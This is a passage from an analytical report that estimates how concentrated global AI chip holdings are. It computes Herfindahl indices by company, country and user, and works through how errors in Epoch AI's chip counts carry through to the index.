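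The evidence for treating Chinese companies as a single holder is that Beijing can overrule what they want to buy. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow H200 exports to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit up to a million chips, and reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million by January. Very few arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, when most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports despite demand from Chinese technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China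 withholds import approval* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped these shipments and has no current plans for more. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP cites, that is about 89,000 H200s, each equal to one H100e. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth some $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have booked most of it as sales that quarter. The stockpiled chips make up more than half of China's official holding in the baseline, but they are hard to place in any ownership table until someone establishes who has paid for them.

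China's domestic chip supply is growing but does not meet demand. Huawei reportedly aims to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which is expected to fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI gives the chip's 4-bit speed as 2,000 trillion operations per second. If its 8-bit speed is half that, those 750,000 chips would equal about 0.38 million H100e. IFP's comparison of H200 exports with Chinese production implies a lower figure, with China able to make only about 0.25 million H100e in 2026. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply cannot keep up.

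Beijing's control over chip imports is evidence of strong influence over Chinese companies, and perhaps of what it could do in a crisis, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing decides what they run on the chips they have. ByteDance and Alibaba still don't pool their data centres. Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the Chinese stock to treat as belonging to a single holder. They reach buyers through scattered brokers, often a few hundred at a time, and one $120 million order was for an electrical appliance company. Epoch AI doesn't know how much these buyers overlap with the official ones.

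The same test has to apply to the United States. The US government decides which chips American companies may export and to whom. It licensed H200 sales to ten named Chinese companies, put a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the US, and required exporters to certify that American customers would not face shortages. If that sort of power is a reason to count Chinese companies as one holder, it is hard to see why Google and Microsoft should count as two. Beijing's control over its companies is plausibly tighter, but treating the two countries differently on that basis requires a judgement about degrees of political control, which chip counts cannot provide.

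Splitting China's chips among many firms is therefore the most consistent choice for an index of companies. Treating China as a single holder would add 74 points to the index at the median smuggling estimate.

### Counting by country

Treating each country as a single holder produces an index of countries. The seven named firms are all American and own 15.69 of the 20.1 million H100e, or 78.1 percent. That share contributes 6,093 points to the HHI, and China's official chips bring the total to 6,121, which gives an effective number of 1.6 holders. This is a lower bound, because the residual includes other American owners such as Tesla. If the entire residual were American, the US share would be 94.7 percent and the HHI would reach its upper bound of about 8,990. Moving the median estimate of 0.66 million smuggled H100e to China would raise the lower bound to 6,167 and reduce the upper bound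 to about 8,430.

The result is similar if each chip counts toward the country where it is located, regardless of its owner's nationality. IFP estimates that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which contributes 5,625 points. In their dataset of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of compute in the US and 15 percent in China as of March 2025. Those two shares alone contribute 5,850 points.

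Pilz and colleagues' estimate of China's share is nearly three times Epoch AI's. If it were right for ownership too, China as a single holder would add 225 points to the company index instead of 28. Epoch AI's sales-based figure is more reliable for this purpose, because Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers so little of the world's capacity that they warn adding a single system can change the distribution significantly. In their data, China's share climbs to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then falls, and they are unsure whether this really happened. Smuggling could explain part of the difference between the two estimates, but even 1.6 million smuggled H100e would raise China's share to only 13 percent.

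A country index suits questions about governments' leverage. Akimitsu makes this point about refined minerals, where the holder that matters is a state that exercises its power through export licences. The same is true of AI chips, and US leverage extends beyond the 78 percent that American companies own. Pilz and colleagues note that the US could block the supply of chips to other countries' national projects if those projects threatened its dominance. The country index is useless for questions about competition between companies, since a merger of Google and Microsoft would leave it unchanged.

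### Government-owned machines

Governments used to own the largest AI computers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, still led the world in June 2023, with 16-bit computing capacity equal to about 14,600 H100s. That capacity is 0.07 percent of the baseline stock and would add less than a hundredth of a point to the HHI.

Pilz and colleagues classified each system in their dataset as private, public (belonging to a government or university) or mixed. A system is mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. The private share of computing power rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to about 15 percent. The best company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and the best public ones grew 1.9-fold.

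The true public share is probably far below 15 percent, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are. Suppose, using invented rates for illustration, that the dataset includes half of all public capacity but only 12 percent of private and mixed capacity. The 15 percent then represents 15 / 0.5 = 30 units of real capacity and the other 85 percent represents 85 / 0.12 = 708, so the public share is about 4 percent. The baseline also supports a low figure. Outside China, nearly all government chips must be in the residual, which is 16.6 percent of the stock. A public share of 15 percent would take up most of that residual, leaving almost nothing for Tesla, the smaller neoclouds or smuggled chips.

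Some of the residual consists of laboratory machines. Epoch AI assigns all of AMD's MI300A chips to "Other" because AMD designed them mainly for scientific computing, including at US national laboratories. These chips were a minority of AMD's 2024 AI sales, and AMD itself is a small supplier.

Companies own most of the projects labelled "sovereign AI", which Epoch AI calls "a marketing term without a clear definition". These projects accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue. An index by owner should credit the companies with the chips, though the 25 percent funding rule would be a sensible way to flag projects in which the state has a real stake. Treating all the projects as state property would change the index little. The roughly 1 million H100e that these customers bought in the first three quarters of 2025 would add 5 points to the index if five governments held equal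 shares, and 25 points if one government held them all.

No public count of military and classified systems exists. But Nvidia's and AMD's revenue includes chips sold for secret clusters, so the world total already counts them without identifying their owners. Only processors that a government designed for itself would be missing from the total. To add 10 points to the HHI, one military would need 3.2 percent of the world's compute, or about 0.64 million H100e, which is more than xAI owns. That would take about 0.75 GW, assuming the baseline's average power for Nvidia chips and Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws twice its chip power. Agencies that run classified work on a cloud company's chips add nothing to the government's holding, because the cloud company still owns the chips.

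## Should chips be credited to their owner or their user?

A global index has to credit chips to their owners for now, because the available estimates identify the owners of 78 percent of the world's AI compute but the users of less than half. An index by user would probably be between about 500 and 1,100, lower than the baseline of 1,248.

Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so the baseline does not list OpenAI separately, although OpenAI probably used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other AI developer. The chips it uses are counted mainly under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those Anthropic uses are counted mainly under Amazon and Google.

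### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are laboratories inside larger companies. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Developer | Millions of H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
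| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough internal split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough internal split |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Data-centre capacity |

The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. This is more believable than the lower figure implied by reported spending. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, and 42 percent of OpenAI's compute would be only 0.73 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had 0.47 million, and that a site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had another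 0.2 million. Those two sites nearly reach the lower figure, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs. Its spending may have risen late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent, which could explain why its share of spending is lower than its share of capacity.

For DeepMind, the hard part is dividing up Google. Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million of Google's 4.98 million H100e were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take 35 percent of that half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57 percent of the other half:

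$$3.42 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57 \text{ million H100e}$$

The two percentages are guesses that could easily be wrong by a third, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. The split for Meta is no more certain. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's running chips to Meta's AI lab and the rest to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

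In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running compute, and that these five developers together probably used less than half. The range reflects uncertainty about how much compute was running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

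The September estimates fit the May finding. They add up to 6.13 million H100e for the five, or 38 percent of the world's 16 million. If chips took six months to start running, the world total would fall to 12 million and the same estimates would make up 51 percent of it. But DeepMind and Meta's laboratory would also have fewer running chips, so the five would have about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

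### What an index by user can show

With 16 million H100e as the total, the squared shares of the five developers add up to

$$10.9^2 + 9.9^2 + 7.4^2 + 6.2^2 + 3.8^2 \approx 325$$

This is a weak lower bound because the other 62 percent of running compute has no named user. If a single unnamed user had all of it, the HHI would be about 4,130. The same two calculations for owners gave 1,248 and 1,524.

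The lower bound rises to about 525 if Google and Meta are each counted as one user, instead of only their AI laboratories. Google's total is then 2.31 million H100e, made up of the internal half of its chips and DeepMind's part of the cloud half. Meta's is 1.81 million, made up of its running chips and a small amount that it rents. This is the better comparison with the baseline, which also treats each company as one holder. Google can also move chips from advertising to DeepMind.

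| Chips credited to | HHI from named holders | HHI with a cap on unnamed holders | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners (baseline) | 1,248 | up to 1,317 | 66% |
| Companies using them | 525 | up to about 1,090 | at least 44% |
| Laboratories using them | 325 | up to about 1,000 | at least 34% |

The cap for owners is still CoreWeave's holding. For users it is OpenAI's 10.9 percent, which is a generous limit for nearly everyone. Microsoft is the most likely exception, because nobody outside the company knows how much of its large fleet it uses itself.

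AI 2027 divided the entire stock at the end of 2024 among end-users. However, it assigned about 40 percent to "rest of the US" and "rest of the world", so the exact index can't be calculated from its figures. It also assigned all of Google's chips to Google's own work, which is hard to reconcile with the size of Google's cloud business.

### Counting each chip once

A table that lists both cloud companies and their tenants can easily count the same chips twice. To avoid this, write $c_{ij}$ for the compute that company $i$ owns and company $j$ uses. Then

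$$\text{owned by } i = \sum_j c_{ij} \qquad \text{used by } j = \sum_i c_{ij}$$

Totals by owner and totals by user add up to the same stock, so an index can use either set. If it takes some companies from one set and some from the other, it must first subtract each tenant's chips from the owner's total to avoid counting them twice.

Adding OpenAI and Anthropic's 2.93 million H100e to the baseline table without subtracting them from their owners' totals would count those chips twice. The HHI would rise by 110 points to about 1,358, and the shares would add up to 114.6 percent.

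Crediting chips to their users correctly requires knowing who rents how many from whom, and no public source gives the full split. As an illustration, suppose OpenAI rents 1.1 million H100e from Microsoft, 0.4 million from Oracle and 0.24 million from CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents 0.8 million from Amazon and 0.39 million from Google. After subtracting the rented chips from their owners' totals, the HHI is about 1,000. This is lower than the baseline, whereas the careless version gives a higher HHI than the baseline.

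The fall has a simple cause. If an owner with share $a$ rents out a share $t$ to a company that has no other chips, the index changes by

$$(a-t)^2 + t^2 - a^2 = -2t(a-t)$$

Crediting chips to a tenant instead of their owner lowers the HHI if the tenant has no other chips and rents only part of the owner's stock. Crediting the Indiana campus to Anthropic instead of Amazon would lower the HHI by about 47 points. Crediting chips to a tenant that rents from many small owners raises the HHI, because it combines scattered chips into one holding.

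### Joint ventures, parent companies and subtenants

Some data centres have several owners. Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is building, will belong partly to outside investors, as xAI's second Memphis site already does. Epoch AI credits such sites to the technology company behind them and warns against using its figures as a statement of financial assets. Crediting investors with half of xAI's second site would lower the HHI by only about 3 points, but the choice of whom to credit will matter more for an owner of Meta's size. The owner of a building may have no claim on the chips inside. At Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, while Oracle reportedly buys all the compute. OpenAI uses that compute and, as far as Epoch AI knows, owns none of it.

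SpaceX's takeover of xAI only changes a holder's name in the baseline. Its later rentals are a better test of the rule. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of the first Memphis site, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The owner's share stays the same, but crediting that much compute to Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI would add about 19 points to an index by laboratory, at end-2025 values.

Microsoft is hard to classify because it rents chips from neoclouds and then rents some of them out again. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Microsoft also had 72 percent of CoreWeave's running chips, crediting it with them would raise the HHI by about 88 points. That change also requires deciding whether Microsoft or its customers should be credited with the chips it rents out.

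Who counts as the user can also depend on who pays for the compute. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's figure. They may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. When Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute, and Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Counting the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models as OpenAI's could raise its share of running compute from 10.9 to 13.6 percent.

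Anthropic is also becoming an owner. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7 chips directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Crediting every TPU to Google is right for the baseline but would be wrong for 2026, when Anthropic is due to receive roughly 600,000 of these chips. They are equivalent to 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's total in the baseline.

### When does a chip enter the stock?

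A chip changes hands several times before it is used. Nvidia first holds it as inventory, then delivers it and records the revenue. The buyer is often a server assembler, which sends the finished machine to a cloud company for installation. Epoch AI mostly counts chips from when the maker records the revenue.

The count excludes Nvidia's inventory, which was valued at $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. That figure doesn't convert directly into computing capacity, because companies value inventory at cost and some of it is unfinished. At the average selling price, it would be about 1.1 million H100e. Adding that much to the stock, with Nvidia as the holder, would lower the HHI to about 1,150.

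The delay after the sale matters more. If a holding was $S(t)$ at time $t$ and installation takes $L$, the fraction running is

$$\frac{S(t-L)}{S(t)}$$

An owner that has grown quickly has a lower fraction of its chips installed, because more of them are new. Counting only installed chips would also remove an inconsistency, since the figures for xAI already count running chips.

The calculation below uses Epoch AI's estimates of the share of chips running at Google (69 percent) and Meta (74 percent). It assumes Meta's share for Microsoft, for Oracle and for Amazon's Nvidia chips, and uses 75 percent for all other owners. Amazon's own chips need no reduction if the 1.4 million Trainium2s it described as "landed" were running, though Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean only that they had been delivered. The total running is 15.3 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's 16 million.

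| Owner | Share of chips sold (percent) | Share of chips installed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Oracle | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CoreWeave | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| xAI | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Google loses the most, and the HHI falls to about 1,170, but the size of Google's loss is uncertain. In May, Epoch AI put Google's running compute at around 4 million H100e, which would leave its share at about a quarter.

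### Are chips piling up in warehouses?

In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) argues that installation takes years and that speculative purchases of chips nobody can yet use explain almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth. The best-known support is a late-2025 remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because it lacked buildings ready for them. Tunguz, an investor, quotes the remark on his blog.

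Zitron's other evidence is an August 2026 investigation with *The Guardian*, which found that Microsoft had about 2.2 million chips. Zitron puts their capacity at 1.993 GW and cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 GW are for AI chips.

These numbers fit Epoch AI's estimate better than they fit the warehouse theory. They imply 906 watts per chip, too little to run a Hopper with its server and network, so the 1.993 GW is probably chip power alone. A fleet of Hoppers and Blackwells with that average would be 59 to 71 percent Hoppers, which matches Zitron's description. It would have 3.2 to 3.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI credits Microsoft with just under 3.5 million at the end of 2025. So Microsoft may have had nearly all of those chips running by the following summer. That suggests a delay of months, perhaps longer than the three months Epoch AI takes as typical, though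 it is weak evidence about chips bought in 2026. Zitron couldn't establish whether the data covered chips set aside for OpenAI. If it didn't, Microsoft had even more running.

Epoch AI argues against a large backlog on the grounds that customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install. So far they have kept buying, and NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. This is only indirect evidence against a backlog, because buyers can stockpile chips for a while to secure supply. SemiAnalysis rejects the related claim that half of the data centres planned for 2026 are late, which it attributes to forecasts that count every announcement as a firm plan.

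The dispute matters much more for the amount of usable compute than for its concentration. If all owners had the same fraction of their chips in storage, no share would change. If only half of Microsoft's chips were running and the other owners' figures stayed as in the table, Microsoft's share would fall to about 12 percent. The HHI would fall only to about 1,140, because the other owners' shares would rise.

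### When does a chip leave?

A chip should leave the stock when its last owner switches it off for good, even if it lost most of its book value long before, because writing down a chip's value does not reduce computing capacity. Depreciation schedules are also disputed. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which he says will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at Alpine Macro replied that such fears are overstated.

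Epoch AI's count still includes retired chips. It expects chips to last three to six years, though some last longer. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites Microsoft's cloud service, which announced that it would retire three older Nvidia models in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch. Individual chips may have been younger, since Microsoft could have bought them well after launch.

Resale is a separate problem for an ownership index. When asked about chip lifespans, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to the second-hand market, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Epoch AI's method keeps a resold chip in the world total but still credits it to the first buyer. If hyperscalers sell old chips to many small companies, the index will overstate concentration.

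Neither problem was large at the end of 2025, when about two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old. Removing all of Google's TPU v4s, a model from 2022, would lower the HHI by about 4 points.

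## How does uncertainty about chip counts carry through to the index?

Allowing for errors in the chip counts, the HHI is probably between about 1,100 and 1,400, and the top-four share between about 63 and 69 percent. The baseline values are 1,248 and 65.9 percent. These ranges are fairly narrow, given that most of Epoch AI's intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median. An error affects the indices only if it changes the shares, and many errors hardly change them. Epoch AI publishes no interval for either index, so the ranges below are calculated from the baseline holdings.

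### Errors that cancel

An error that affects every holding by the same factor cancels out of the shares, just as a change of unit does. If every owner had a fifth less compute, the world total would be about 16 million H100e instead of 20.1 million, but the HHI would still be 1,248.

Few real errors change every owner's total by the same percentage, which would leave the HHI unchanged. An error in Nvidia's total sales comes close, because Nvidia's chips make up about 13.7 million of the 20.1 million H100e. If Nvidia sold 10 percent more than estimated and each of its customers has 10 percent more of its chips, the HHI falls to about 1,215. If it sold 10 percent less, the HHI rises to about 1,290. The HHI changes because Google's TPUs stay the same, so Google's share shrinks when everyone's Nvidia holdings grow. Epoch AI's model differs from Nvidia's own shipment figures by about 7 percent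 of capacity. If that gap is real, closing it would lower the HHI by only about 23 points.

Shared errors also mean that two companies' intervals can overlap without putting their order in doubt, as Epoch AI warns. Meta's Nvidia holding has an interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million H100e, and Google's has one of 0.95 to 1.58 million. Both could be 1.5 million only if Meta's figure were 18 percent too high and Google's 18 percent too low. An error in Nvidia's total would move both figures in the same direction, so only an error in how Epoch AI divides that total could cause this.

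### One holder's error

An error in one holding changes the index in the same way as a purchase of that size. If holder $i$ has slightly more than estimated, by an amount $\delta$, then

$$\Delta HHI \approx \frac{2\delta}{C}\left(100\,s_i - HHI\right)$$

At the baseline, the change is negative for holders with less than about 12.5 percent of the stock. *Market Definition* (2024), a paper on how merger analysis depends on which firms count as competitors, derives the same condition. In its extreme example, two firms have size 1 and a third has size 98. Leaving out the largest firm cuts the HHI from over 9,600 to 5,000, even though the market becomes smaller.

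The next table applies the formula to each baseline holder in turn, assuming that it has 10 percent more compute than estimated and that the other holders' compute is unchanged.

| Holder with 10 percent more | Change in HHI | Change in top-four share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | +61 | +0.8 |
| Microsoft | +16 | +0.6 |
| Amazon | 0 | +0.4 |
| Meta | −2 | +0.4 |
| Oracle | −8 | −0.3 |
| CoreWeave | −7 | −0.3 |
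| xAI | −5 | −0.2 |
| Chinese owners | −13 | −0.4 |
| Residual | −41 | −1.1 |

Equal errors in every count cancel, so each column sums to zero apart from rounding. Google has the largest effect on the HHI, followed by the residual, which is well ahead of Microsoft. The residual affects the top-four share more than any named company does. The chips about which least is known therefore have a large effect on both measures, even when their owners are too small to add anything to the sum of squares.

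For larger errors, recalculating the index is better than using the formula. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e, with a median of 3.73 million. At the lower end, Google has 4.32 million H100e in total, the world has 19.44 million, and the HHI is about 1,170. At the upper end, Google has 5.80 million, the world has 20.92 million, and the HHI is about 1,355. The top-four share moves only from 64.7 to 67.2 percent.

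Errors of the same size in Amazon's holding have almost no effect on the HHI. Removing 0.66 million H100e raises it by 10 points, and adding 0.82 million raises it by 13. The HHI rises in both cases because Amazon's share is almost exactly at the threshold, where the index is lowest when only Amazon's holding varies.

The table assumes that any extra chips also add to the world total. That is right for TPUs, because Google's holding and the world total depend on the same estimate of production. It is usually wrong for Nvidia's customers, because Nvidia's total sales are known much better than how those sales divide among buyers. If Microsoft has half a million more H100e than estimated, the HHI rises by 27 points when the world total grows by the same amount, but by 92 points when those chips were already counted in the residual.

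*Market Definition* also suggests identifying which assumption decides a yes-or-no question. In its study of a merger between two grocery chains in Washington State, the HHI after the merger exceeds 1,800 if the market excludes warehouse clubs, regardless of which other types of store it includes. For AI compute, no plausible error in one holding takes the index over 1,800. Google would need about 8.8 million H100e, 77 percent more than estimated. The index is closer to the lower threshold of 1,000. It would stay above 1,000 even if Google's holding were tiny, but another 2.35 million H100e in the residual would take it below. Whether the stock is classified as moderately concentrated therefore depends more on the world total than on any company's holding.

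### Random errors raise the index

Suppose two companies each own half of the world's chips, but their shares are estimated at 60% and 40%. The HHI then comes out at 5,200 instead of 5,000. Because the HHI squares each share, this error raises the index no matter which company's share is overestimated.

In general, let the estimated share be $s_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ is zero on average. When the estimated share is squared, the cross term $2s_ie_i$ averages out, but $e_i^2$ does not. The average index is then

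$$E\left[\sum_i (s_i+e_i)^2\right] = HHI + \sum_i \text{Var}(e_i)$$

For a bell-shaped distribution, the standard deviation is roughly the width of the 90% interval divided by 3.3. Google's interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.49 million. Allowing for the matching change in the world total, this is 1.8 percentage points of share, which gives a variance of 3.3. Microsoft has no published interval, but if its relative uncertainty were the same as for Meta's Nvidia chips, its variance would be about 5. Meta, Amazon and Oracle together add about 4. The variances sum to around 12 points, or 1 percent of the index.

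Whether to add or subtract those 12 points depends on how the estimates relate to the true holdings. If the estimates scatter around the true holdings, as survey answers might, an index calculated from them tends to be too high. In Epoch AI's simulations, however, each draw is a possible true holding scattered around the estimate, so the average HHI over many draws is higher than the HHI of the medians. On that reading, the baseline of 1,248 is about 12 points too low.

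The bias is much larger when shares come from a small sample. If someone picked $N$ units of compute at random and looked up who owned each, the estimated HHI would be too high by $(10{,}000 - HHI)/N$ on average. With 50 units and a true index of 1,248, that is 175 points. Hall's *Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data* proposes a simple correction for small counts, with patents as the example. The index is biased upward, although the paper's abstract describes the bias as downward, which is the right direction for a measure of diversity such as one minus the index.

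Noise can even produce an interval that does not contain the estimate. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of how language models' recommendations are spread among brands, reports 16 such intervals for measures of concentration. In one case, the estimated Gini coefficient is 0.231 and the interval runs from 0.310 to 0.454. The study's intervals come from resampling, which redraws the data many times and recalculates the measure each time. Resampling adds noise to the shares, which would explain why this interval lies above the estimate.

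The top-four share has a related bias when the ranking is uncertain, since a holder may rank fourth partly because its count was overestimated. If two holders are equal and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the larger estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ above the truth. This hardly affects the baseline, because the interval for Meta, in fourth place, starts at 1.87 million H100e, while Oracle's estimate is just over 1 million. The bias would matter more for a top-five share. If Oracle and CoreWeave both had 1 million H100e, and their estimates each had a standard deviation of 0.2 million, picking the larger estimate would add about half a percentage point to the share.

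### Three ways to combine the errors

The crudest way to get a range for the index is to compute it once with the lower end of every company's interval and once with the upper end. For the companies without intervals, reasonable guesses are 2.7 to 4.5 million H100e for Microsoft, 2.1 to 2.9 million for Amazon and 0.7 to 1.5 million for Oracle. With the world total fixed at 20.1 million, the lower ends give an HHI of about 860 and the upper ends about 1,840.

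That upper figure is impossible because the seven named firms would own 19.17 million H100e, leaving 0.93 million for everyone else, which is less than Chinese companies alone are estimated to have. Akimitsu's rule for such data is to use the sum of the listed quantities as the total when it exceeds the published total. Recalculating the total from the holdings narrows the range to between about 1,150 and 1,340, because most of the errors now cancel. But there is no good reason to expect every estimate to be too low at once. If the five hyperscalers' errors were independent, the chance of all five holdings being above their 95th percentiles would be about one in three million.

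A better method is to draw each company's holding at random from its own distribution, add up the holdings and calculate the index, and repeat this thousands of times. High and low draws then partly offset each other. With the same intervals, this gives an HHI of about 1,150 to 1,370. However, it draws Microsoft's and Meta's Nvidia chips independently and keeps the residual fixed at 3.34 million H100e. When a draw gives Microsoft half a million more H100e, the world total rises by the same amount, although in reality those chips would have to come from another Nvidia customer.

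The third method avoids this by drawing the totals first and then dividing them:

1. Draw Nvidia's total sales.
2. Draw the hyperscalers' combined share of those sales, then draw how the five divide it, making sure that the parts add up to the whole.
3. Subtract the Nvidia chips of CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers, which have their own estimates. What is left belongs to the residual. If the result is negative, discard the draw.
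4. Draw the volumes of TPUs, Trainium, AMD and Huawei chips, and assign them to their owners.
5. Add up each owner's chips, and add up the owners to get the world total.
6. Divide the residual among hidden owners, or leave it out of the sum of squares as the baseline does.
7. Calculate the shares and the HHI, rank the holders again, and add up the top four.
8. Repeat about 10,000 times, and report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each index.

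The percentiles have to be taken after the index has been computed for each draw, because an index calculated from every holder's 95th-percentile holding is not the 95th percentile of the index. With 10,000 draws, the ends of the range would be accurate to within a few points, so further draws would add little, and the assumptions about the inputs matter far more.

The second step accounts for a link between the hyperscalers' shares that independent draws leave out. Epoch AI chose these shares to fit the combined figures that Nvidia reports, so if one company's share is too high, another's is probably too low. Epoch AI cautions that this link may be "evidential, not causal". If Amazon bought fewer chips than estimated, that did not necessarily allow Microsoft to buy more, but given the known total, it would be evidence that another company bought more than estimated.

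It is harder to tell how errors in Google's TPU and Nvidia counts are related. One industry analyst claims that a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities. If so, a low TPU count should go with a high Nvidia count, and Google's total would be more certain than either part. If the two counts were perfectly negatively correlated, Google would have between 4.65 and 5.50 million H100e, and the HHI would range from about 1,210 to 1,315 with everyone else's holdings fixed. If the counts were always too high or too low together, the HHI would range from about 1,140 to 1,400.

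Errors can also persist over time. Suppose the estimates for four equal quarters are each uncertain by 30 percent. If the errors are independent, the total for the year is uncertain by only 15 percent, but if all four have the same cause, it is uncertain by the full 30. Uncertainty about Broadcom's profit margin on TPUs is one such shared cause, so a simulation should draw the margin once and apply it to all the quarters it covers.

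### The range from drawing totals and splits

The third method can be approximated without a simulation by working out how far each source of error moves the index and combining the results. The table uses half the width of each 90% range.

| Source of error | Assumed 90% range | Effect on HHI | Effect on top-four share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU capacity | 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e | ±91 | ±1.2 |
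| Nvidia's total sales | ±10 percent | ±36 | ±0.7 |
| Hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia compute | ±4 percentage points | ±82 | ±2.4 |
| Division among the five hyperscalers | ±25 percent each, ±33 for Oracle | ±60 | ±1.6 |
| Huawei, AMD and Trainium | Mostly Epoch AI's intervals | ±20 | ±0.5 |

If the five sources are independent of one another, their effects combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

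$$\sqrt{91^2 + 36^2 + 82^2 + 60^2 + 20^2} \approx 142$$

Adding the 12 points for random error gives an HHI of about 1,120 to 1,400, equivalent to between 7.1 and 8.9 holders of equal size. The top four holders have between about 63 and 69 percent of the stock.

| Method | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|
| Interval ends, world total fixed | 860–1,840 | 54–80% |
| Interval ends, world total recalculated | 1,150–1,340 | 63–68% |
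| Each company drawn independently | 1,150–1,370 | 63–69% |
| Totals and splits drawn together | 1,120–1,400 | 63–69% |

Sampling totals and splits together gives a wider range for the HHI than sampling each company independently. Although it lets shared errors cancel, it also lets chips move between the hyperscalers and the residual, which changes the index a lot.

The least certain assumption in the calculation is the four percentage points for the hyperscalers' combined share. It is about the size of the gap between the 50 percent of revenue that Nvidia attributed to large cloud companies for most of 2025 and the 46 or 47 percent in Epoch AI's finished estimates. A separate check by Epoch AI, using a rough model based directly on capex, suggests that the assumption is reasonable. The model put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue at about 18 percent and Meta's at 11,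 compared with 21 and 13 in the main estimates. Nvidia sold about 9 million H100e that year, so the lower shares would move around 0.46 million from these two companies to the residual. The HHI would fall by about 65 points, and the top-four share would fall to 63.6 percent.

In the notes to its sales table, Epoch AI describes its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers as "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. Huawei's errors have little effect on the index, but independence between the five sources is also only an assumption. If all five errors moved the index in the same direction by the full amount in the table, it would be about 960 or about 1,540. This is very unlikely, and both values are well below 1,800.

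### Past corrections as a test

Epoch AI has corrected its data several times, so these ranges can be checked against actual errors. The table shows the effect of putting each error back into the baseline on its own.

| Error put back into the baseline | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,248 | 65.9% |
| TPU capacity before the January 2026 revision | 1,137 | 64.1% |
| 2.5 million Trainium2 chips instead of 1.4 million | 1,259 | 67.1% |
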